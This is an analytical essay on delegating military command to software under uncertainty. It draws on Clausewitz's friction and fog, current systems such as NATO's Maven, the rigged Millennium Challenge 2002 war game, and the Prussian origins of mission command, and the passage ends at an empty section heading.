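# Human-machine teaming in military command: delegating when uncertainty remains

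## What commanders do and what machines now do for them

In human-machine teaming, people and machines divide a task and depend on each other's work. In a military headquarters, most of the machines are software. Some programs merge reports from satellites, radars and patrols into one map, some propose how to use the available aircraft or fuel, and some steer uncrewed boats, aircraft and ground vehicles. The people are commanders, who hold legal authority over a force, and the staff officers who gather information and write orders for them. Commanders have always had to delegate because nobody can see or decide everything in a battle. They now delegate part of this work to software, which cannot be disciplined or tried in court.

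### Command and control

In the military phrase "command and control", command is the authority to decide and direct a force, with responsibility for what it does. Control is how a commander follows what the force is doing and adjusts it. The retired US Air Force general Hinote (2024) uses "command" for both in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*. The distinction is useful here because software can take over much of control while command stays with a person.

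The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine manual written mainly for middle-ranking officers, divides command into five elements: three that a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two that a commander does (making decisions and leading).

Responsibility is the expectation that someone will perform a duty to a commonly accepted standard. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. In Australia, it passes from the Defence Act 1903 through the Chief of the Defence Force to each commander below. Accountability means accepting the outcomes of action and inaction, and commanders bear it "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". Decision-making covers understanding the situation, choosing, and dealing with risk. Leadership is the art of influencing people, and it matters most when orders are ones nobody would want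 to receive.

A commander can give a subordinate the authority to decide in a specified area and responsibility for particular tasks, but keeps overall responsibility and accountability. The manual's example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen that resulted in a serviceman's death, the loss of an aircraft and a number of civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command, whose region included Yemen, accepted responsibility in public testimony for everything done and not done there. Under Australian law, a commander may also be criminally liable for subordinates' violations of the law of armed conflict if the commander knows or is reckless about the violations, and fails to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report them.

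A human subordinate who accepts an order becomes answerable along with the commander, but software does not. Even people who want to give software much more to do accept this. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, urges the Pentagon to organise AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) as subordinates under human commanders, but grants that an agent ordered into a position does not become answerable as a person would. Nichols concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk.

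Whether a machine could supply the judgement is a separate dispute. The Australian Defence Force asserts, without arguing for it, that command depends on actions only human beings can perform, however far technology advances. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith, leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise strategic judgement itself. Even if a machine one day judged better than any general, somebody would still have to be accountable for relying on it.

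### One order, out and back

The Australian manual lists four elements of control: direction, feedback, information and communication. To see all four in a single order, suppose a brigade headquarters learns that an enemy column is moving towards a river. At midnight it orders a battalion of several hundred soldiers to march three hours to a bridge and be holding it by dawn, at six, so that a supply convoy can cross.

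A commander's order begins with information. A patrol's sighting of vehicles on a road is only data. Staff officers add the time, place and number, work out what the sighting means for the operation, and pass this to the commander, who uses judgement to understand what to do. By then the sighting may be two hours old. The patrol may have counted farm lorries, or the enemy may have sent the vehicles down that road for the patrol to see. The Australian Defence Force gives officers a rough scale for such cases: incomplete information is better than none, information that comes too late is worth the same as none, and inaccurate information is worse than none, presumably because people act on it.

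Next is direction, in which the commander decides and the staff write the order. The most likely fault at this stage is misunderstanding. The Australian manual notes that written documents are rarely read and understood as intended. For example, a brigade might order a battalion to "hold the bridge", meaning that it should keep the bridge open for a convoy. A battalion commander who has not heard of the convoy, and who is about to lose the position, might sensibly blow the bridge up. A good order therefore includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. For the same reason, many armies favour mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how.

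The order still has to reach the battalion, and Australian commanders learn to assume that an enemy or a fault will disrupt their communications. If jamming delays the order until two in the morning, the battalion loses two hours, and the headquarters may not know it.

Finally, feedback consists of the reports that let a headquarters compare the plan with what is happening. These reports travel over the same bad links, and the people who pass them on may distort them. A battalion commander who expects a reprimand for being late has a reason to say the march is going well, and the Australian Defence Force warns that a commander whose subordinates dread giving bad news will work from faulty assumptions. How much feedback a force needs depends on the task. Submarines normally receive direction and send reports only occasionally, whereas troops landing from the sea under fire need constant contact.

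The manual's example of a chain that worked is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Germany had more capable radars, but Britain was better organised to use what its radars detected. Reports went first to a filter room, where staff resolved conflicts between them. Operations staff combined the result with sightings from ground observers and data on friendly aircraft, and sector controllers then guided fighter pilots towards the attackers. The pilot Peter Townsend recalled that the German air force knew Britain had radar but never imagined that the readings were reaching a pilot in the air. This is a teaching example that leaves out much else that decided the campaign, but it shows that a better sensor improves only one link in the chain and that the commander's gain depends on all the others.

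### Friction and fog

Soldiers have two old words for what goes wrong with an order like the one about the bridge. One is friction, which the Prussian general Clausewitz explained in *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, by describing a journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to finish the last two stages of the day easily, covering four or five leagues on a high road with post-horses, the fresh horses hired at stations along the way. But the last station but one has no horses, or only very bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road is poor, the night is dark, and after much trouble the traveller is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodgings.

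Friction is the sum of the accidents, errors, fatigue and resistance that make simple things hard in war. Clausewitz wrote, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult". *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) illustrates the idea with an airline flight. The incoming plane is late, the gate changes, and the aircraft needs maintenance. By the time it is ready, the crew has run out of permitted working hours, and the airline cancels the flight. No enemy interfered and no single problem was serious, but together the delays caused the cancellation.

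The battalion can be delayed too. If the order arrives at two, a three-hour march still gets the troops to the bridge before six. But Clausewitz mentions a battalion that rain keeps marching for perhaps eight hours instead of three, and at that pace the troops would arrive at ten. He adds that a battalion is made of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make delays worse. An enemy can add to this friction, but Garard treats friction as a condition of acting in war at all, which no side can turn on or off.

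Fog is the missing, late, false or ambiguous information on which people take decisions in war. Clausewitz wrote of planning in a twilight that, like fog or moonlight, makes things look larger and stranger than they are. He thought most reports in war were false. Contradictory reports at least make an officer stop and check, but Clausewitz was more worried about reports that support and exaggerate one another until the commander acts in haste on a picture that turns out to be wrong throughout. His warning applies to any method of combining sources, because reports that share an error will agree with one another. Fog also hides a commander's own forces, as when the brigade does not know at six in the morning where its battalion is. Garard reads Clausewitz's remark that three-quarters of what matters in war is hidden as applying to a commander's own force as much as to the enemy's.

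Friction affects what a force can do, and fog affects what its commander can know. Each causes the other. One of Clausewitz's examples of friction is a mist that stops a report from reaching the general, who then lacks the information in it. The distinction matters when a headquarters is offered new software, because a better map does not make a wet road easier to travel.

### Describing, recommending and acting

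A machine can describe the situation, recommend an action, or act. The same product may do more than one of these, so it helps to ask what it is doing in a given task.

Software that only describes would put the enemy column and the battalion on the brigade's map. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns streams of sensor data into a shared picture for commanders. The system doesn't recommend or decide anything, but it influences their decisions, as any briefing does. NATO's Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is a current example. Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) in March that the alliance was installing it in its operational headquarters to improve "situational understanding and decision making", and that the alliance was still in the early stages of learning what it could do. Maven already does more than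 draw maps, and in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 it automated the opposing force's scripting and responses.

Some software recommends a course of action, meaning one worked-out option for achieving a military task, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. For example, an algorithm can match aircraft that need refuelling in flight to tankers, and Hinote points out that an experienced planner can quickly tell whether it is matching them well. NATO's system for air-to-air refuelling, DINO SAAR, is already in operational use, according to Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026). Other recommendations are much harder to judge. In a battle over radio frequencies, Hinote observes, people have no accepted way to picture what is going on and may be unable to follow the machine's reasoning in the time they have.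 A person still formally makes the decision, but may have little basis for it. Software that gathers information or recommends actions for a person to decide on is commonly called a decision-support system.

An autonomous system goes further by choosing and carrying out actions for some period without a person directing each one. The term also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as a boat that picks its own route through a search area. For weapons, Hepworth and colleagues take the most cited definition from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, under which a system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They add that autonomy comes in degrees.

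Navies are trying out many machines of this general kind. NATO (2026) counted 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies at REPMUS, an exercise that Portugal hosted in September. An uncrewed system isn't necessarily autonomous, though, since a sailor ashore may be steering it by radio the whole time. In a clearer, civilian example, Nichols runs dozens of AI agents at home, as a hobby, to find and buy underpriced computer hardware. They work around the clock within the intent Nichols has given them, including when Nichols is out of reach.

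Use of such tools is wide but uneven in 2026. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, is open to about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). More than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That number is little evidence of how command works in battle, because when ChatGPT was added to the platform at the end of August, the approval covered unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

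Maven is closer to operations. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached that milestone on 22 June and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network. The milestone means that the software meets the requirements NATO's operational command set for it, not that staffs use it well. About 550 people have worked with it at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, now has access. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) that the generals and admirals are convinced, and that the resistance comes from officers of his own rank who would rather stay with PowerPoint.

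A commander who wants to hand part of the bridge order to software has to answer three questions. What will stay uncertain, however good the software is? Should someone at headquarters, someone at the bridge, or the machine make each decision? How should the team of people and machines be built so that it notices its own mistakes and keeps working when the radio fails? The commander has to answer the first question before the others, because dividing up decisions sensibly requires some estimate of what the deciders will not know.

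## Estimating which uncertainty technology can reduce and which will remain

A good sensor can find an enemy column that nobody has noticed, but not a decision that the enemy commander has not yet made. Much of the dispute over AI in war is about how often commanders face each kind of uncertainty. Clausewitz and several later writers argue that no amount of observation and calculation will make a war go reliably to plan, though some premises of their argument are stronger than others.

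### Why wars do not go to plan

Clausewitz was answering theorists who hoped to make war a branch of the natural sciences. The retired US Air Force officer Barry Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, gives the example of Dietrich von Bülow, who argued in 1804 that success depended largely on the angle between two lines drawn from the ends of an army's base of operations to its objective. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, Bülow believed, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Clausewitz thought such geometry useless. He objected that these theories looked for fixed quantities where everything varies, counted only material things, and ignored what the other side does.

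Information in war also comes a piece at a time. Clausewitz observed that a new fact seldom overturns a plan. More often it makes the commander hesitate, so uncertainty grows along with knowledge. Suppose a drone shows the brigade at one in the morning that the enemy column has stopped. The staff know more than they did at midnight, but now they have to work out whether the column has broken down, is refuelling, or is waiting for a second column that nobody has seen.

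Even a perfectly informed commander would face friction. Clausewitz compared it to walking in water, where the simplest natural movement becomes hard. He wanted generals to understand friction partly so that they would not expect more precision than it allows.

The enemy is another source of uncertainty. A mechanic works on inanimate matter, but in war, Clausewitz wrote, "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". The historian Alan Beyerchen's *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) discusses Clausewitz's image of two wrestlers, who get into positions that neither could reach without the other's weight and resistance. Nobody could predict the course of the bout by adding together the wrestlers' intentions, or the course of a war by adding together two generals' plans.

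Beyerchen's own contribution is to connect these observations with the mathematics of nonlinear systems. A system is linear if its output changes in proportion to its input and the whole equals the sum of the parts. The second condition lets an analyst solve the parts separately and add up the answers. A system that breaks either condition is nonlinear. Some nonlinear systems are also chaotic, meaning that differences too small to measure at the start can grow to produce a completely different result.

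Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, and Beyerchen describes how such a device behaves. A pendulum released over three equally strong magnets darts among them in a long, intricate path before it settles. It follows Newton's laws, but nobody can make it repeat its path because nobody can release it from exactly the same point twice. An observer can predict the general kind of motion but not the exact path. In war, likewise, a small failure may lead to defeat, but nobody can calculate beforehand which one will.

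Nonlinearity rules out an exact forecast of a campaign, but people often stretch the argument too far, since it leaves open how far ahead a good approximate forecast can reach. Beyerchen shows that war has the ingredients of a nonlinear system, such as feedback and interaction, and that Clausewitz noticed them. *War Is the Storm* (2022), from the US Naval War College Review, goes further and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory. But nobody has equations that reproduce the course of real wars, so nobody can say how fast small errors grow in one. The weather is chaotic too, yet forecasters give useful warnings several days ahead.

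Clausewitz wrote that the difficulties are smaller in the lower ranks, where officers have fewer ends and means to consider and can see most of the relevant facts. He also thought them smaller where results are material than where they depend on somebody's will. If he was right, software should help much more with routing fuel lorries than with predicting when a government will sue for peace.

### Five sources of uncertainty

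Watts reconstructs eight sources of friction from *On War*: danger, physical exertion, imperfect information, resistance within one's own force, chance, physical and political limits on using force, the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy, and a mismatch between ends and means. Machines change this list a little, since an uncrewed boat has no crew to become frightened or tired. For judging software, though, asking why the commander doesn't know something is more useful, because each cause has a different remedy. Nobody may have observed the fact, or a record of it may be wrong. It may also depend on chance or breakdown, on the commander's own side, or on an enemy who will react.

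Sensors and AI reduce uncertainty most about facts that can be observed but have not been. A drone with a heat-sensing camera may show within minutes whether a bridge is standing, or whether the vehicles on a road are tanks or farm lorries, and image-recognition software can search far more pictures than a staff could look at. Weather, cover, jamming and decoys still hide things, and observations go out of date. A column driving at 20 kilometres an hour may be 10 kilometres from where a half-hour-old image shows it. Images do not show fear, loyalty or intention, although these sometimes leave visible traces, such as abandoned vehicles.

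People have no reason to recheck a record they don't know is wrong. For example, a brigade's database may list a bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes, based on a survey done before a flood. Software can compare databases, flag contradictions and prompt staff to recheck anything older than a set date. But it will not find an error that every copy shares, and it can spread that error faster than a clerk would. Outdated records contributed to the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.

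Beyerchen uses the mathematician Henri Poincaré's distinction between kinds of chance, some of which can be calculated. When many small causes add up, statistics work well. A transport officer with good records can estimate how many lorries will fail on a night march without knowing which ones, and software that monitors the engines may also identify the ones most likely to. When a tiny cause grows into a large effect, averages are little help in predicting a particular case. Poincaré also noticed that people divide up the world to study it, then attribute it to chance when two of the parts interact. The brigade's planners, for example, may work out the convoy's route and leave the movement of refugees to somebody else. Neither they nor a program without data on refugees would then predict that the two will meet on the bridge.

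Even calculable risks add up quickly over many steps. Suppose that getting the battalion to the bridge takes twenty steps, from encrypting the order to posting the last sentry. Every step has to succeed, and a failure in one doesn't change the odds of failure in the others. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all twenty succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If each succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so an operation made up of competently performed steps still goes wrong somewhere nearly two times in three.

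The same arithmetic shows how much new equipment can help. Making one of the twenty steps perfect, for instance with a faultless sensor, raises the chance of success only from 36% to 38%. Allowing every step an independent second try raises it to about 95%, because both attempts at a step fail only one time in 400. Second tries take time, so slack in the timetable may help more than the sensor. The model is crude, because real operations survive some failed steps and real failures often share a cause. If a storm stops the lorries and the radios together, for example, trying again during the storm will help little. Still, a staff officer should not assume that an operation is 95% reliable because each of its components is.

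Uncertainty about one's own side should be the easiest to remove, since a friendly unit can carry a transmitter that reports its position. But a headquarters also wants to know how the fight is going, and gathering that information has drawbacks. The historian Martin van Creveld writes in *Command in War* (1985), part of which is reprinted in the collection *Coping with the Bounds*, that the US Army built the most extensive and sophisticated signals network in history in Vietnam, yet the network could not keep up with what General Creighton Abrams called a "bottomless pit" of demand for information.

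Reports through the normal channels were often late, inaccurate or irrelevant, so commanders flew out by helicopter to look for themselves. A company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander about a thousand feet above him, and the division commander higher still. Each wanted the men on the ground to tune to a different frequency and explain the situation.

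Statistics could be just as unhelpful. Van Creveld notes that a fall in enemy-initiated attacks might mean that the enemy was too weak to attack, or so strong that it had no need to. He concludes that pressure from the top for more figures eventually produced inaccuracy and uncertainty. He still called modern communications and data processing absolutely vital, and blamed excessive specialisation and centralisation for damage that the army could have avoided. An AI that summarises reports could relieve some of the overload he described. But it could also let a general question a platoon leader every ten minutes, and many armies decentralise partly to prevent such interference.

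*Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, another Naval War College Review article, argues that sensors, networks and autonomy appear to reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others, and may introduce new ones. A brigade that delegates scouting to autonomous drones faces uncertainty about the drones' behavior as well as the enemy's.

An enemy who reacts is the hardest case, and the game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the brigade's version, the enemy column can take the north road or the south road, and the battalion can block only one in time. If the enemy goes north with probability *p*, and the battalion blocks north with probability *q*, then the battalion guesses right with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If the enemy decides by tossing a fair coin,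 *p* is one half, and the battalion's chance of guessing right is one half whatever *q* is. Even a supercomputer with a record of every earlier choice would do no better on average, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one.

The limit applies only to predicting the enemy's choice. If a drone sees the column turn onto the north road while the battalion can still move, the commander can respond without having predicted the turn. Speed can therefore make up for a lack of foresight, which is a good argument for faster machines, at least until the enemy learns to feint or to choose later.

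### The case for clearing the fog

American officers made the optimistic case most confidently in the 1990s. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1996, called for a "system of systems" that would join sensors, command networks and precision weapons. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularised the related idea of network-centric warfare in a 1998 article. They argued that if every unit can see what all the others see, it needs fewer reports and orders, so the force acts sooner and the enemy runs out of options. Watts quotes the hope that American commanders would "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and a Washington policy centre's forecast of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy" for one side and no information at all for the other.

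The optimists had some evidence. The US Army planned to put more than 1,200 computers into a reinforced brigade. In its simulations, commanders with the digital network made faster and more accurate decisions than those without it, according to Thomas Czerwinski's essay in *Coping with the Bounds*. The coalition that defeated Iraq within weeks in 1991 already had satellites and guided weapons.

Watts looked for signs that friction was declining in that war, but judged that the winning side's difficulties were about the same in scope and magnitude as those of the German army that overran France and the Low Countries in May 1940. His comparison counts against the claim that technology had removed uncertainty. But both armies won quickly and overwhelmingly despite their difficulties, so the persistence of friction is not in itself a reason to reject the technology. Watts argues that the total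 amount of friction matters less than the balance between the two sides. A network may therefore be worth having even if the brigade still faces considerable friction, as long as it leaves the enemy with more.

Other soldiers worried about planning on the optimistic assumption. *Crack in the Foundation*, a paper H.R. McMaster wrote at the US Army War College, challenged the assumption of "dominant knowledge" in future war. By 2004, Watts thought the most troubling friction in America's recent wars had come after the main fighting, especially in Iraq, where the United States was struggling to turn a military victory into a stable country. A better picture of the battlefield does little to reduce this kind of friction, which comes from a mismatch between ends and means.

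In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) goes further than the optimists of the 1990s. Lacey expects AI to be able to do every cognitive task at least as well as people by 2035. Machines will then entirely run the decisive early battles of a war, Lacey argues, and any country that insists on keeping people in the loop will lose. The evidence Lacey gives is mostly about speed. Maven made targeting five times faster, adding Anthropic's language model Claude made it another ten times faster, and the United States planned and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days.

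That is about 340 strikes a day, which is a measure of output. Van Creveld complained that the Americans in Vietnam measured output because it was often the only thing they could measure accurately. The figure doesn't show how many strikes hit what the planners believed was there, or how the strikes affected Iran's conduct of the war. But persistent friction doesn't refute Lacey's main claim, which requires only that a machine acting in seconds on poor information will usually beat a staff that takes an hour to act on equally poor information.

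In Military Strategy Magazine, Smith is more cautious about machines taking over but also expects a large change. AI can increasingly find, compare and combine information, and generate courses of action, much faster and on a much larger scale than unaided people can. Producing a sophisticated assessment may therefore no longer distinguish strategic experts from anyone with access to a good system. Smith still defines strategy as relating ends to means under interaction and uncertainty, whether people or machines do the reasoning. If good analysis becomes widely available, the enemy will have it too and will be harder to outguess.

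### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known trial of the ideas of the 1990s was Millennium Challenge, a war game held in July and August 2002. US Joint Forces Command, then the headquarters for developing new ways of fighting, ran the game. Spoils of War's *The US Military Rigged a War Game* reports 13,500 participants, nine training sites, 17 simulated locations and a budget of $250 million. The American side, Blue, was testing effects-based operations, in which planners choose actions for their effect on the enemy as a whole system, and "operational net assessment", a shared analysis of that system. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, Red, which represented a country much like Iran.

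Six days before play began, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters, "This is free play", and added that Red had the ability to win. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) presents this promise alongside Van Riper's later complaint to the Army Times.

Van Riper had already seen umpires assume an exercise's result when he commanded Red the year before in a game called Unified Vision 2001. War on the Rocks recounts that the umpires told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated its concepts.

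In 2002 Van Riper kept his orders off the radio, where Blue could have intercepted them, and by his account sent them by motorcycle courier instead. He then struck first at a fleet of 16 American warships and amphibious vessels, by OODA Loop's count, and launched some of the attacks from commercial ships. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes.

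The organisers refloated the fleet and restarted the game. Van Riper said they then ordered Red not to shoot down approaching aircraft, barred some of its weapons and made it reveal where some of its units were. He told the Army Times that the event "simply became a scripted exercise". His memorandum of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge*, described limits on Red's freedom that could distort any assessment of the concepts being tested. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive requested the memorandum in 2013, and it became public in 2024.

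General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart by asking whether it was better to die on the first day and do nothing for the next 13, or to come back to life and get 13 more days of experiment (quoted on the web page *Millennium Challenge*). With thousands of troops waiting at training sites, that was a good reason to carry on. But a restarted game can test a concept only if the enemy stays free to react. *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, published by Task & Purpose, notes that Joint Forces Command acknowledged constraining free play to produce a Blue victory. The command's 752-page official report nevertheless called the game a "major milestone" and the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful", according to The Spokesman-Review.

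Van Riper's evidence has limits too. He described his evaluations as subjective, and his team could watch Blue apply its concepts but could not see what the new technical systems contributed. The ten-minute defeat was simulated, so it depended on how programmers modelled missiles and ships' defences and cannot show that a real fleet would have sunk. Still, Blue's methods failed in the opening against an opponent who was free to act unexpectedly. Blue's eventual victory is hardly evidence, because the organisers had arranged it.

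### Winning without certainty

This doesn't prove that people handle uncertainty better than machines. The perfectly random enemy is a simplifying assumption. Real commanders have habits, doctrine, tired troops and a limited choice of roads, and people who try to act at random usually fall into patterns. If the enemy takes the north road 60% of the time, a battalion that always blocks north will make about ten more interceptions over a hundred nights than it would by guessing. Once the enemy notices and avoids the north road, a battalion that still blocks it every night will do worse than if it tossed a coin, so a good predictor has to watch for the change and sometimes be unpredictable itself.

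Programs already do this in games of hidden information. In January 2017 Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Without seeing its opponents' cards, it calculated how often to bet (including bluffs), call and fold with each possible hand, so that an opponent could gain very little by learning how it played.

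Stratego is closer to war, since each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the other cannot see. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches against expert players in 2022. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego program far stronger than the best human players. These programs sometimes guess wrong or have bad luck, but they still win in the long run. So the fact that uncertainty will remain does not mean that a machine cannot outperform a commander.

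There are good reasons not to assume that success at poker will carry over to a military campaign. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the strategic studies scholar James Johnson (2022) argues strongly that war is not a game. (The OODA loop is the US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) In a shorter version for the Washington think tank CSIS, Johnson points out that AI has excelled in games with clear rules and a controlled setting, whereas an enemy in war often changes the rules or invents new ones. Libratus could rely on a deck of 52 cards, but Blue's planners had no list of the ways Red might use a merchant ship. Predictions also get worse where data are scarce or somebody has tampered with them. Nobody has a large set of data on nuclear crises, for example, so a program would have to learn from simulations.

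Johnson concludes that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. His reasons do not support so strong a conclusion. Novelty, thin data and deception also defeat people, as Blue's human commanders discovered, and Johnson grants that human decisions in such conditions are far from perfect. Friction gives a commander good reason to plan for surprises with or without the software, but whether to use it for a given task depends on how it compares with the people who would otherwise do that task. A comparison made in 2022 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

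### Questions to ask of a system that promises to clear the fog

A staff that hears such a promise, from a company or from its own superiors, can ask:

- Which of the commander's unknowns does the system reduce? A better camera does nothing about a wrong load limit, or about an enemy who has not yet decided.
- How old is each item by the time the commander sees it, and how far could the thing have moved since?
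- When several sources agree, did they observe separately, or did they copy one record?
- How many other steps have to succeed before the system's output makes any difference, and how reliable are they?
- What single event would stop both the system and its backup?
- When the system gives odds, have they been right? Of the events it called 80% likely, about eight in ten should have happened.
- Who played the enemy in the trials, and what did the organisers forbid them to do? Did the umpires assume any ability that the trial was supposed to test?
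- Did the system do better than a competent staff with the same information and the same time?
- What will the enemy change once it knows about the system, or has one like it?
- What new reports and checks will the system demand, and whose work will they interrupt during a fight?

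## Choosing how far to decentralise

In 1778 the American rebels' commissioners authorised a naval captain, John Paul Jones, to attack the British "in the manner you shall judge best". They did not know which English harbours were badly guarded, but they did not need to, because Jones would choose the target. He picked Whitehaven and landed a raiding party there on 23 April. When the candles meant to start the fires went out, the crew looked for another light, found some tar, and set fire to the ships. *Clarifying Command* (Friedman and Garard, 2020) uses the raid to illustrate mission command, which it describes as a way to reduce the need for certainty.

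A commander who lacks information can try to collect more of it at headquarters. Mission command instead reduces how much headquarters has to know. If a battalion finds its bridge blocked, and its commander knows that the purpose is to get a supply convoy across, the battalion can look for another crossing without asking headquarters and waiting for an answer.

Friedman and Garard compare this with the other ways of commanding that van Creveld identified. Under command by direction, the commander makes decisions in person, which worked for Napoleon in 1806 but failed in 1812. Under command by planning, the commander settles as much as possible beforehand in written orders, as in the German plan for invading France in 1914, and the force suffers when events depart from the plan. Under command by influence, the commander trains and selects subordinates, tells them the priorities, and trusts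 them to act. Most operations mix the three. The commissioners gave Jones a free hand, for example, but he took the helm himself when a boat had to go up a narrow channel.

### From Jena to Moltke

Accounts of mission command usually start with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. Reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau then rebuilt the army with a general staff and better-educated officers. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), the manual that sets out American mission command, traces the idea in a fairly direct line from those reforms to German regulations of 1888. However, it wrongly dates Jena to 1809 and lists Helmuth von Moltke among the reformers, although he was five years old at the time of the battle.

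Historians who have studied the German records describe a much less direct route. David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* summarises two of the main German studies, by Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg. Leistenschneider concluded that Scharnhorst's reforms gave later reformers a starting point but did not lead directly to mission command. The 1812 drill regulations called for skirmishers to use their own judgement, but the 1847 edition restored prescribed formations for most of the army. The decisive change came in December 1858, when Prince William, then regent, told generals to stop intervening prematurely in their subordinates' work, partly because he thought such interference stifled the "desire, love and joy of service".

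New weapons soon gave the order a tactical use. Breech-loading rifles made a dense column an easy target, so infantry had to spread out, and a colonel could no longer direct a whole regiment by voice. Moltke, who had become chief of the general staff in 1857, applied the same thinking to whole armies. In his instructions of 1869, he advised commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. He wanted orders to be shorter and more general the higher the headquarters that issued them.

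Moltke is best known for remarking that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. But *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) points out that he also thought it a serious matter to abandon a well-made plan without pressing need. Other German officers doubted that an army could attack effectively unless every unit followed a standard drill. The term *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", appeared in print only in the 1890s, and the advocates of independence prevailed only after decades of argument, when new regulations came out in 1906.

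### What initiative won and cost in August 1870

When war with France began in 1870, Moltke had three armies near the frontier. He wanted the Second Army to hold the French in front while the First Army, under Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, struck them from the side and rear. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, Moltke meant to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August. Steinmetz had orders to gather his army around the town of Tholey, but he marched it south onto roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army.

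On the morning of 6 August, German cavalry rode into Saarbrücken and found French troops on the heights of Spicheren, just beyond the town. The Germans took them for a rearguard covering a retreat. General Georg von Kameke, whose division was the first to arrive, attacked and ran into an entire French corps. His division might well have lost on its own. But other German commanders heard the guns and marched towards them without waiting for orders, while the French generals nearby gave the corps little help. By night the French had withdrawn.

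The Germans had won a battle and a foothold beyond the Saar, but had lost roughly two men killed or wounded for every Frenchman. Steinmetz's troops blocked the Second Army's routes and cut its main body off from its leading units, which made it very hard to supply everyone, and Moltke lost his chance to encircle the French close to the border. The blog post *Franco-Prussian War* (2009) quotes the historian Michael Howard, who concluded that Moltke's own generals were becoming a greater threat to his plans than the enemy was.

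Steinmetz put his army on the wrong roads, but Kameke started the battle, in the mistaken belief that the French were leaving. Popular accounts tend to blame Steinmetz. Weapons and Warfare says that he wilfully disobeyed because he wanted the glory of attacking first. The Prussian general staff later erred towards leniency. It passed no judgement on Steinmetz in its published study of the campaign, and it generally chose historical examples that would encourage officers to use their initiative, including some in which initiative had ended badly. It is uncertain how much Moltke lost, since the French might have retreated before 9 August anyway.

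Spicheren shows a limit of the usual argument for decentralising, which is that the person on the spot knows most. The people there could see the French but misjudged how many there were, and they could not see what their attack would do to the movements of two armies. The attack succeeded partly because the French were passive, so the victory is weak evidence that attacking was a good decision.

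Waiting for orders could also be harmful. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle of Prussia's war with Austria in 1866, General Albert von Bonin had permission to advance early but chose to wait for orders from his direct superior, so his leading troops did not move until 9:30 a.m. General Constantin von Alvensleben marched towards the firing without orders and reached the battle in time to relieve Prussian units on the verge of defeat.

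Moltke responded to Spicheren by taking back control of road assignments, which had gone wrong. From then on, only the royal headquarters could make or change them. He restricted the First and Second Armies for about a week in mid-August while they had to move together, left the more distant Third Army alone, and loosened control again for the pursuit that followed. He did not try to salvage the original plan, because he believed that once troops had won a battle, strategy should give way and build on the result.

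Even the tighter control did not restrain Steinmetz. At Gravelotte on 18 August, he sent his troops into a frontal assault before the decisive attack on the French flank had begun, and they suffered heavy losses for little gain.

### The seven principles when an order fails

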